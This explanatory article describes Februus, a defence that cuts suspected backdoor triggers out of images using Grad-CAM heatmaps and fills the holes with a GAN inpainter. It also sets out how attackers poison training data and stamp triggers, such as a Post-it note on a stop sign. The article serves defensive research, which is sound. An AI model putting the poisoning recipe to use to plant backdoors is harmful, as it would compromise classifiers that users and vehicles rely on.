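# Februus and the use of generative inpainting to remove backdoor triggers from images

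## Backdoored image classifiers and the idea of repairing the input

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a type of traffic sign or the name of a person. A backdoored classifier works normally unless the picture contains a particular visual pattern, the trigger, in which case it returns a label that an attacker chose in advance. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2020) proposed Februus, a defence that alters the picture and leaves the classifier unchanged. Februus cuts out the region that most influences the classifier's answer, fills the hole with a generative network, and gives the result to the same classifier.

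Training a large image classifier takes a lot of computing power, so many users pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in such a network.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

To backdoor an image classifier, an attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on copies of some training images, labels these copies as the target class, and adds them to the training set. The attacker then trains the network as usual. Because every stamped image has the target label, whatever else it shows, the network learns to rely on the trigger.

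Stamping has a simple formula, which Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, write roughly like this:

x′ = (1 − b) ⊙ x + b ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask b is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. The trigger replaces the original pixels, so recovering the clean image requires finding b and then guessing the missing part of x.

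Gu and colleagues tried the method on a detector for US traffic signs, using 8,612 images that they sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. One of their triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

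A buyer would naturally test the network on images held out from training to see whether it reaches the promised accuracy. This test cannot find the backdoor because none of those images contains the trigger. But the backdoor does leave traces inside the network. In the traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network that still preserves where features are in the image. Februus depends on a trace of this kind.

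The attacker needs to poison only a small part of the training data. Doan and colleagues followed the same recipe in their 2020 experiments and poisoned 10%, mainly to match earlier studies, but they report that 1% was enough for the trigger to work every time. In their German traffic-sign set, which has 35,288 training images, 1% is about 350.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly, with or without a defence in place. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The formal definition in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) counts only images whose true class is not the target. This is sensible because, if the target is "speed limit", classifying a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit"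 is no evidence that the attack worked. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly after the defence is applied. Sun and colleagues abbreviate it to BA, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, calls it "robust accuracy".

Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean pictures of traffic signs and 1,000 that contain the trigger, none of which shows the target class. The figures below are invented.

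| | Clean images read correctly | Triggered images read as the target | Triggered images read correctly | Triggered images read as something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 970 | 990 | 8 | 2 |
| Blur every picture heavily | 600 | 20 | 590 | 390 |
| Put a grey square over anything like a sticker | 950 | 20 | 550 | 430 |
| Remove the sticker and repaint the sign beneath | 950 | 20 | 930 | 50 |

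All three defences cut the attack success rate from 99% to 2%, so that measure alone does not distinguish them. The blur lowers clean accuracy from 97% to 60%, which makes the classifier unfit for everyday use. The grey square does not harm clean accuracy, but its recovered accuracy is 55%, so a car with this defence would misread almost half of the stickered signs, though not in the way the attacker planned.

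Recovered accuracy cannot replace the other two measures either. *BackdoorBench* notes that attack success and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to some other wrong class. Two defences with the same recovered accuracy can therefore have very different attack success rates.

Sun and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with masks in two rounds, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 93.3% with no defence. The original version of PatchCleanser kept it at 89.9%, but recovered accuracy was only 43.9% and attack success was 55.0%, so nearly every triggered image that it failed to recover still went to the attacker's class. Their own variant reduced attack success to 1.9% and raised recovered accuracy to 86.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 57.6%.

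Researchers often leave some of these numbers out. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers reported attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively.

### Repair the model, reject the input, or clean it

A defender who has to use a classifier of doubtful origin can try to repair the classifier itself. Fine-Pruning, an early method, removes neurons that clean images barely activate and then trains the remaining network a little further. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the model, and the defender can then retrain the model to ignore it. These methods are attractive because the defender does the work once, before deployment, and the classifier runs at full speed afterwards.

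Repairing a backdoored network by changing its weights can do damage that average accuracy hides. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut attack success to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, yet the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 classes of equal size, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains elsewhere can easily offset. The paper also cites two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone came back, so a low attack success rate right after the repair may not last. Repair methods that change the weights also usually need some trusted clean data, often with labels.

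A defender can instead leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. STRIP, a detector from 2019, only flags suspicious inputs at run time. That may be enough for a building with face recognition at the door, where the system can refuse the visitor and call a guard. However, detection does not remove the trigger, and Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemPurify* that the flagged image is then of little use to any system that needed its content.

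The remaining choice is to clean the image and still classify it. Doan and colleagues chose this for situations "where denial of a service is not an option", such as self-driving cars. A car that discards its image of a stop sign because of a sticker is in the same position as a car that never saw the sign. Relying on a detector would also make vandalism easy, since anyone with the right sticker could make a sign unreadable to the car, whatever the target class.

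Still, this argument does not settle every case. A car could slow down when its sign reader reports a problem, and for the door lock a refusal is clearly safer than a guess. Cleaning is also risky because the classifier still returns a label when the repair goes wrong, and nothing warns the driver that part of the picture was made up. If the defence treats every input, this risk extends to clean pictures, which are the majority. Whether cleaning is the better choice therefore depends on how often repaired images get their true labels and how much the treatment reduces accuracy on clean images.

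### What Februus assumes about attacker and defender

Doan and colleagues, all at the University of Adelaide, posted the method online in August 2019. They published it in December 2020 at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), which dblp's *ACSAC 2020* (2020) lists as a virtual event. They released their code with the paper, along with ten backdoored networks that cover five different triggers. They use the term "Trojan", while most of the later literature uses "backdoor".

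Februus is meant to defend against a strong attacker, who controls the training of the classifier and picks the trigger, the target class and the share of poisoned images. The trigger is visible, and a person could bring it into a real scene, for example as a Post-it note on a sign, a flag on a T-shirt or a tattoo on a face. It is also input-agnostic, meaning that the same pattern makes the classifier assign an image of any class to the target class. The attacker may know how Februus works but cannot interfere with the training of its inpainting network.

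The defender receives the finished classifier, including its weights, but does not know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. The defender also has clean unlabelled images, which are easy to collect, and a smaller labelled test set. Doan and colleagues describe the method as free of "costly labeled data". That is true of the training, but the defender uses the labelled test set to decide how large a region Februus may cut out before accuracy suffers.

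Februus is a white-box defence, as Sun and colleagues use the term, because it has access to the classifier's weights. A black-box defence needs only the classifier's outputs, which are usually all that a customer of a cloud service sees. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, put a grey-box category between the two for defenders with partial access, and Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for defenders who also have the training data, which would make Februus grey-box. Under any of these definitions, Februus must compute gradients inside the classifier, so a customer who can only send images and read labels cannot run it.

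Februus needs the classifier's gradients to make a heatmap, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the predicted class. Researchers developed heatmaps to explain neural networks' predictions. For a correctly classified stop sign, the heatmap should have high values on the lettering or the outline. Februus makes its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a standard tool.

Inpainting is filling in a missing part of a picture with plausible content, as photo editors do to remove a stranger from a holiday picture. The model that does this, the inpainter, has no information about what was really there. It produces content that fits the surroundings, which may well be enough for a classifier. The inpainter in Februus is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator classifies images as real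 or generated. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The training images don't need labels because they serve only as examples of real pictures.

Februus first computes the heatmap for the class the classifier has just predicted and cuts out all pixels above a set value, the removal threshold. An input-agnostic trigger should be the hottest region on the map, because it has to outweigh everything else in the picture to work on every image. The GAN then fills the hole, and the classifier, which still contains the backdoor, labels the restored picture. Februus does this to every incoming image without checking whether it contains a trigger, so on a clean stop sign it will cut out and repaint part of the sign.

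## Finding and cutting out the suspected trigger

The first step in undoing a stamped trigger is to find the mask b, the set of pixels it covers. *DeepCleanse* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), the first version of the Februus paper, proposed estimating b from a Grad-CAM heatmap. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) had already used Grad-CAM to look for triggers, and the final Februus paper credits it for this.

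### From a prediction to a heatmap

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and its maps preserve position, which the fully connected layers after it lose. This is also the layer where Gu and colleagues found neurons that fired only for their yellow square.

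Februus starts by letting the classifier label the picture as usual. Call the predicted class c and its score s, where s is the raw number before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The last convolutional layer has feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with Z cells. Februus computes the gradient of s with respect to every cell, that is, how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over a whole map gives one weight for the map:

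w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂s / ∂A_k(i, j)

A filter with a large positive weight raises the score of class c when it responds. The heatmap H is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero:

H(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) ), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their heatmaps sometimes covered more than the object in question. (The notation here follows theirs. In the Februus paper the index on the weights runs over the layers of the network, although the method uses only one layer.)

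The heatmap depends on which class score is used to compute it. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a heatmap of the cat from the score for "cat" and one of the dog from the score for "dog". Februus uses the predicted class, so if the network labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit", the heatmap shows the evidence for "speed limit". The word STOP is not evidence for that label, so its cells should be at or near zero, while the sticker should stand out.

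Februus then scales the heatmap so that its values run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Call the result H′. Every pixel p with a value above the removal threshold τ goes into the mask M, and a flat, neutral colour g replaces those pixels:

M(p) = 1 if H′(p) > τ, otherwise 0

x_cut = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ g

The second line has the same form as the attacker's formula for stamping a trigger. M is the defender's estimate of b, and a blank patch takes the place of the trigger pattern.

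Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. An older way to find influential regions is to cover one part of the image at a time and watch how the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gives very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation, which matters if the defence has to treat every frame from a car's camera. However, covering parts of the image requires only the classifier's outputs, while Grad-CAM also requires its weights. Doan and colleagues nevertheless called the method "black-box" in the title of *DeepCleanse*, meaning that the defender need not know whether the network or the image is compromised.

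The weights w_k are an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and Februus deletes a whole region. A high value on the heatmap is therefore good evidence that a region matters, but it does not guarantee that removing the region will change the classifier's output.

### A worked example

Take a traffic sign of 32 by 32 pixels and a network whose last convolutional layer produces maps of 4 by 4 cells. Each cell then stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Suppose that there is a sticker near the bottom of the sign and that the scaled heatmap looks like this (the values are invented):

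| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Row 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Row 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With a removal threshold of 0.8, only the cell with the value 1.00 passes, so Februus blanks 64 of the 1,024 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. At 0.7, a second cell passes and the blanked area doubles to 12.5%. At 0.5, three cells pass and Februus blanks 18.75% of the image.

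The example copies each value to its whole block. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation to enlarge heatmaps when they combine them with finer visualisations, so values change gradually between cell centres. This would give the hole a different shape. To the right of the hottest cell's centre, the value falls from 1.00 to 0.30 over eight pixels and drops below 0.8 after about 2.3 pixels, although the block extends four pixels from its centre. Upwards, towards the cell with 0.75, the value stays above 0.8 for 6.4 pixels. If the sticker filled exactly the hottest block, a threshold of 0.8 would leave a strip of it on either side and cut into the clean area above. Smooth enlargement makes the heatmap look more precise, but it adds no information about where the trigger is.

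### How coarse the real heatmaps are

The four tasks in the final Februus paper use small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), Belgian traffic signs (BTSR) and the faces of 170 people from the larger VGGFace2 collection. The network's architecture determines the resolution of each heatmap. In the networks that Doan and colleagues tabulate, each pooling layer halves the width and height of the grid. The convolutions keep the grid the same size if they pad the borders of their input, as is usual in networks of this type.

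The CIFAR-10 network has two pooling layers before its last convolution, which shrink the image from 32 pixels across to 16 and then to 8. The German sign network has three, which leave a 4-by-4 grid, as in the example above. The face network is a VGG-16, a standard design with 16 layers. Its four pooling layers reduce 224 pixels to 14, the same figure that Selvaraju and colleagues give for VGG networks. The Belgian sign network is a ResNet18, another standard design, which normally shrinks its input by a factor of 32.

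| Task | Image | Heatmap | Pixels per cell | One cell as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 8 × 8 | 4 × 4 | 1.56% |
| German signs | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 | 6.25% |
| Belgian signs | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 2.04% |
| Faces | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 0.51% |

How well a trigger fits the grid depends partly on luck. The CIFAR-10 trigger, a flower of 8 by 8 pixels, fills four cells if it lines up with the grid but touches nine if it is shifted by a pixel or two both horizontally and vertically. The Belgian trigger is a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels in the middle of the sign, the same size as the central cell of a 7 by 7 heatmap. If the sticker is also in the exact middle of the image, it coincides with that cell, which is nearly the best case for the defender. A small trigger in the centre of a German sign would be harder to cut out cleanly, since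 a 4 by 4 grid has no central cell and the four cells around the middle make up a quarter of the picture.

A cell's position is also only a rough guide to which pixels produced its value. Every convolution mixes in neighbouring values, so a cell in the last layer can depend on a wide window of the image. Calculated from the layers, this window is 52 pixels wide for the German sign network, which is wider than the whole image, and 196 pixels wide for the face network, whose images are 224 pixels wide. The heatmap is useful only because pixels near the middle of the window usually affect the cell's value most.

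Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM locates ordinary objects, using a VGG-16 and photos from ImageNet. They kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Counting only the network's top answer, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the images. The class was wrong for 30.4%, so for roughly another quarter the network named the object correctly but the box was off. These figures are a reason to test whether the heatmap finds triggers rather than assume it does, although a trigger may well be easier to find than an ordinary object because it is compact and looks the same every time.

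### What SentiNet does with the same heatmap

Chou and colleagues' SentiNet detects suspicious images but does not repair them. Like Februus, it starts with Grad-CAM for the predicted class, but it takes the feature maps after the final pooling layer, where the grid is even coarser. In the German sign network, the heatmap would be 2 by 2 cells. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the heatmap's maximum, which in the worked example would be eight cells, or half the image.

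Such a large mask covers much besides the trigger. On a face recognition network, Chou and colleagues found that the heatmap covered both the trigger and the face. To isolate the trigger, SentiNet splits the image into segments, classifies each one separately and notes which other classes come up with high confidence. It then makes a heatmap for each of these classes and subtracts the resulting masks from the first one. Because the face also supports the other classes, the subtraction removes it and leaves the trigger.

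The method section of the Februus paper describes no such subtraction. Februus instead uses a much higher threshold, which partly serves the same purpose. If the trigger peaks at 1 and the face reaches only 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 separates them. If part of the face reaches 0.8, Februus cuts out that part too.

SentiNet then checks whether the region is malicious by pasting it onto many clean images and counting how often the classifier switches to the suspicious class. A real trigger changes the classification of most images, while an ordinary piece of a face changes few unless it hides much of the picture. To tell a trigger from a region that only hides the picture, SentiNet repeats the test with a meaningless pattern, such as random noise, in place of the region. Chou and colleagues report that, across three types of attack, SentiNet caught 96.2% of malicious images and correctly passed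 95.4% of harmless ones.

Februus skips this check, which makes it much faster. Doan and colleagues report that Februus takes 30 milliseconds to process a face image, including the inpainting, while SentiNet takes about 23.3 seconds.

### Choosing the removal threshold

A lower threshold cuts a larger hole in the image, which is more likely to remove the whole trigger but also destroys more of the picture. Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each classifier, before deployment. The defender measures the classifier's accuracy on clean images with known labels, first without Februus and then with Februus at different thresholds. The defender then chooses the lowest threshold that reduces accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and uses it for every image.

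In an earlier version of the paper, Doan and colleagues described the rule as picking the lowest threshold that "maintains the DNN's performance" (DNN means deep neural network) and called the removal stage parameter-free. The final version, with its 2-point limit, is easier to reproduce and makes clear that the stage does have a parameter, since the defender has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Doan and colleagues suggest that defenders adjust the threshold to the safety needs of the application, and that they can change it later without retraining anything.

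The table shows the thresholds they chose, together with the clean accuracies they reported in 2020.

| Task | Removal threshold | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 0.61 |
| German signs | 0.8 | 96.78% | 95.13% | 1.65 |
| Belgian signs | 0.5 | 97.04% | 95.60% | 1.44 |
| Faces | 0.7 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 0.07 |

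All four losses are below 2 points, as the rule requires. The German signs have the coarsest heatmap, the highest threshold and the largest loss, which makes sense if each extra cell removes another 6.25% of the image. With only four tasks, though, this could be a coincidence.

The face result is odd because a loss of 0.07 points is far below the limit, so the rule should have led to a lower threshold. All four thresholds are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that Doan and colleagues searched in steps of that size. If so, the rule would have stopped at 0.7 only if lowering the threshold to 0.6 raised the loss from 0.07 to at least 2 points, a very steep jump. Perhaps they stopped early, or tuned on images where the loss was larger. The CIFAR-10 result raises the same question, though less sharply. Other researchers later tested different thresholds and found that the choice can matter a great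 deal.

Doan and colleagues' released code has a separate folder for each task, with a script that runs Februus on the task's whole test set. They do not state whether they tuned the thresholds on different images from those used to measure the reported accuracies. If they used the same images, the reported clean accuracies are too high, but probably only slightly, because they picked one value from perhaps ten candidates and the test sets contain between 2,534 and 12,630 images.

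### Why clean images lose a piece too

Scaling gives any heatmap that has positive values a maximum of 1, so the hottest part of the image exceeds any threshold below 1. On a clean image, that part is whatever contributed most to the classifier's correct answer, such as the number on a speed limit sign or the eyes in a face.

Before scaling, the heatmap's values reflect the strength of the evidence. A dominant trigger might produce much larger values than the lettering on a clean sign, and a defender could check this on clean images and leave images with weak heatmaps unchanged. Dividing by the maximum removes this difference. Februus can therefore identify which region of an image matters most, but not whether it matters enough to be suspicious.

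Thresholding can remove more of a clean image than of a triggered one. A trigger tends to concentrate the evidence in one place, as in the worked example, where a threshold of 0.8 removed a single cell. If the evidence in a clean sign is spread evenly over its lettering, with four cells at 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the same threshold removes all four, a quarter of the image.

The 2020 results on traffic signs fit this explanation. With Februus, the German sign network classified 96.64% of triggered images correctly but only 95.13% of clean ones. For the Belgian signs, the figures were 96.98% and 95.60%. This gap probably arises because the hole falls mostly on the sticker when there is one, but on a clean sign it falls on the part the network needs. On CIFAR-10 and on faces, the two figures were within 0.1 points of each other, so the effect does not appear everywhere.

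The losses are so small partly because the inpainter fills the hole. Doan and colleagues note that accuracy suffers if it is left blank. The redundancy in pictures also helps, since a stop sign without the letter T is still red and octagonal.

### What the tuning cannot measure

The defender has no triggered images and so tunes the threshold on clean ones alone. The size of the hole therefore depends on how much of a clean image can be cut out without hurting classification, not on the size of the trigger. A classifier that copes well with missing regions allows a low threshold and a wide safety margin, but one that copes badly requires a high threshold, which may leave part of a large trigger in the picture. Whether that part still activates the backdoor depends on the network, and the defender cannot find out from the tuning. The tuning also cannot reveal triggers that the heatmap misses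 altogether.

In one test on faces, Doan and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the backdoor's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. They write that they could have lowered it further, but only by giving up accuracy.

A defender could avoid the problem by training a second classifier with a known backdoor, choosing a threshold that reliably removes its trigger, and using that threshold on the suspect classifier. But a defender who paid someone else to train the first classifier because training was too expensive is unlikely to train a second one, and the threshold would still be right only for triggers similar to the one they tested.

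The tuning is also the only part of Februus that needs labelled images, but it looks possible to tune without them. Accuracy on clean images falls only when the classifier's answers change from right to wrong, so the loss cannot exceed the share of answers that change. A defender could run Februus on unlabelled clean images and choose the lowest threshold at which fewer than 2% of the answers change, which would guarantee a loss below 2 percentage points on those images. This rule would be somewhat too cautious, because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another and from wrong to right, so the holes would be smaller than the labelled rule allows.

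## Filling the hole: the GAN inpainter and its artifacts

Doan and colleagues write that leaving a grey patch where Februus cut out the suspected trigger lowers a network's performance by as much as 10%, though they don't name the task or give a table. When Februus filled the hole, clean accuracy fell by at most 1.65 percentage points in their 2020 tests. If the 10% figure is right, the inpainter keeps the classifier usable.

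### Why a blank patch is not neutral

A convolutional network can't ignore a grey square on a photograph as a person would, because its filters slide over the whole image and respond to flat grey as they do to anything else. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and showing the results to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The more squares they removed, the more the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, the predictions had little to do with the picture. They changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first, so the black squares themselves must have caused much of the change.

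Other fill colours gave similar results, but the colour can affect which mistake the network makes. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network often classified prairie grouse as black grouse when the masked pixels were black.

Februus usually makes only one or two holes, which look less like a crossword than many scattered squares do, so its blank patches are probably less harmful. But even a single patch can lower a classifier's confidence. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) put a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels over part of a freight car. The square covered less than 2% of the image, but the classifier's probability for "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391. The drops were often smaller when a generative inpainter filled such holes.

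A defender could instead retrain the classifier on images with holes in them. Jain and colleagues removed half of the squares at random during training, and the network then changed its answers much less often. But retraining takes labelled images and computing power, which Februus is meant to save. Some networks already tolerate holes because their developers greyed out parts of the training images to make the networks more robust. The effect of an unfilled hole therefore depends on how the supplier trained the network, and the 10% figure may not apply to other classifiers.

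### The generator and its two discriminators

Doan and colleagues modelled their inpainter on the one that Iizuka, Simo-Serra and Ishikawa (2017) describe in *Globally and Locally Consistent Image Completion*. Its generator takes the picture with a flat colour in the hole, together with the mask M, and outputs a complete picture. Only the part inside the hole is of interest, so the original pixels go back everywhere else:

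x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ G(x_cut, M)

G is the generator, x_cut is the picture with the hole and x̃ is the restored picture.

To fill the middle of a hole sensibly, the generator must use pixels outside it. Iizuka and colleagues used dilated convolutions, whose filters sample spaced-out pixels and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights. Each output pixel then depends on a window 307 pixels wide. With ordinary convolutions the window would be 99 pixels wide, and the centre of any larger hole would depend only on blank pixels. Their generator also shrinks the image to only a quarter of its width and height before enlarging it, because shrinking it further would blur the result.

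The two discriminators are used only during training. The global discriminator evaluates the whole picture, and the local one evaluates the filled region. Iizuka and colleagues merged the two outputs into one probability that the picture was real. Februus gives each discriminator its own loss, as Yu, Lin and colleagues (2018) did in *Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention*. They found that separate discriminators worked better than merged ones.

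Februus also gives its local discriminator a different input. Iizuka and colleagues used a patch of 128 by 128 pixels centred on the hole, which usually included some of the surroundings. Doan and colleagues describe the input as the masked region alone. If that description is exact, only their global discriminator can detect a mismatch between the filling and its surroundings.

### What the discriminators learn

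In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. Once it has become good at this, small improvements in the generated images hardly change its output, and the generator gets almost no guidance. Februus avoids this with a loss from Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. The discriminator D now gives each image a score that can be any number, and training minimises

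L_D = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where E stands for an average over many images. The first two terms push the scores of restored images down and those of real images up. At its best, the gap between the two averages measures the Wasserstein distance between restored and real images, which is the least work it would take to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth.

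Without the third term, the gradient penalty, the discriminator could widen the gap by multiplying all its scores by a thousand. The penalty limits how steeply the score may change as the pixels change. It measures this steepness at x̂, a random blend of a real image and a restored one, and penalises any gradient whose length differs from 1. The target is 1 because Gulrajani and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator has this slope along the lines that connect matching real and generated images.

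Suppose the gradient at some blended image has only three nonzero components: 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Its length is √(0.81 + 1.44 + 0.64) = √2.89 = 1.7. With λ = 10, the value Gulrajani and colleagues used throughout, the penalty is 10 × (1.7 − 1)² = 4.9. If real images score 3 on average and restored ones 1, the first two terms of the loss add up to −2. If the gradient also has the same length at all the other blends, the total loss is 2.9. Dividing every score by 1.7 would narrow the gap from 2 to about 1.18, but it would also remove the penalty, so the loss would fall to −1.18. The discriminator therefore gains almost nothing by exaggerating its scores, and to lower its loss much further it has to get better at distinguishing the images.

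An earlier version of the Wasserstein GAN limited the steepness by clipping the network's weights to a fixed range, which made its discriminators far too simple. Gulrajani and colleagues also tested their loss against the standard GAN loss on 200 randomly chosen architectures, using images of 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as Februus's CIFAR-10 photographs and German signs. With the gradient penalty, 189 of the architectures reached a score of 5 on a common measure of image quality, compared with 42 with the standard loss. A defender needs this reliability when every new task requires training another inpainter.

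### What the generator minimises

The generator's loss has a reconstruction term and an adversarial term. The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the filling and the original pixels:

L_rec = E[‖M ⊙ (x̃ − x)‖²]

Doan and colleagues call this a mean squared error, but their formula omits the square. The defender can compute the term because they make the holes in intact training pictures, so the correct filling is available. The term prevents the generator from painting realistic content unrelated to the original.

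The adversarial term rewards the generator for high scores from both discriminators:

L_gen = L_rec − γ · (E[D_global(x̃)] + E[D_local(x̃)])

The weight γ sets how much realism counts relative to accurate reconstruction. Doan and colleagues first write the adversarial term as the sum of the discriminators' own losses, with a plus sign. Taken literally, this would train the generator to lower the scores of its own pictures, just as the discriminators do. Their simplified formula, which comes next, has a minus sign and agrees with both their written explanation and the algorithm of Gulrajani and colleagues.

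Iizuka and colleagues tested what the discriminators contribute by training their network without one or both of them. With squared error alone, the network filled holes with large blurred areas, and adding only the global discriminator did not fix this. With only the local discriminator, the textures looked realistic but did not fit the rest of the scene. *Generative Face Completion* (2017) reports similar roles for the two discriminators on faces, where the local one sharpened the details and the global one then removed most of the inconsistencies with the rest of the face.

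### Training step by step

The training procedure repeats these steps until the generator stops improving:

1. Take a batch of real images without labels.
2. Cover parts of each image with grey masks of random size and shape at random places.
3. Let the generator fill the holes.
4. Update both discriminators, using the real and the restored images.
5. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, take a fresh batch with new masks and update the generator once.

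The discriminators get more updates than the generator because their scores are useful for training the generator only when the discriminators are close to optimal for its current state. Gulrajani and colleagues used five discriminator updates for each generator update. Iizuka and colleagues instead trained the generator on squared error alone for 90,000 iterations, then the discriminators alone for 10,000, and then all the networks together.

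The masks are random because the defender does not know what the trigger looks like. An inpainter trained only on small holes in the centre might fail on a tattoo near the edge of a face. For comparison, Iizuka and colleagues used one rectangular hole per image, covering 14% to 25% of it.

Iizuka and colleagues also had far more data than Doan and colleagues. They trained their main model on about 8.1 million photographs of scenes, which took roughly two months on four graphics cards. Doan and colleagues used the training images of each task without their labels, which gave them only 4,591 pictures for the Belgian signs. But an inpainter for traffic signs needs less data because it never has to paint a church or a mountain. Iizuka and colleagues adapted their model to building facades with just 550 images, although it had already learned from the 8.1 million photographs. Yu and colleagues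 soon cut the training time for the same collection of scenes from 11,520 GPU-hours to 120.

However, training on random holes prepares the inpainter poorly for some of the holes that Februus makes. A random mask on a traffic sign often covers plain background or an evenly coloured area, which is easy to fill. On a clean sign, the heatmap may place the hole over the digits. The inpainter can therefore have a low average error during training and still perform poorly on the holes that matter for the label.

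### Blur, seams and borrowed texture

The squared error in the reconstruction term causes blur. Suppose the surroundings suggest that a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, but guessing mid-grey gives only 0.25. The reconstruction term therefore favours a colour that the pixel never has, which produces a smear over the whole hole. *Context-Aware Semantic Inpainting* (2017) points out that squared error is also a poor measure of blur, so a defender who checks only squared error may not notice the problem.

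The uncertainty is greatest in the middle of a hole, because pixels near the edge have known neighbours. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of a pixel's error by 0.99 for each pixel of distance from the edge, so an error 20 pixels from the edge counts for about 82% of its full value. They also measure the error by the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. The description of Februus includes neither change.

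A blurred filling removes detail but adds little that could mislead the classifier. If the rest of the picture is enough to identify the object, the classifier should still label it correctly.

Seams appear where the filling does not match its surroundings. Iizuka and colleagues sometimes saw slight colour differences and blended the borders afterwards. Doan and colleagues describe no such step. A seam adds an edge where the original had none, and the first layers of a convolutional network respond strongly to edges. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) suggests that such edges are why flat, blurred or random fillings produce misleading heatmaps, a problem that was smaller with generative fillings. A faint seam is probably harmless in most pictures because it is much weaker than the hard border around a blank patch.

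The filling can also contain texture that belongs elsewhere. *Patch-Based Image Inpainting with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) attributes some of this to local discriminators, which can push the generator towards textures that do not fit the whole picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed everything except the bird from photographs of birds, the inpainter DeepFill-v1 painted feathers and beaks into the background. The test was unfair because the inpainter had not learned to invent a background from an object alone, but it shows that a generator may continue whatever is next to the hole.

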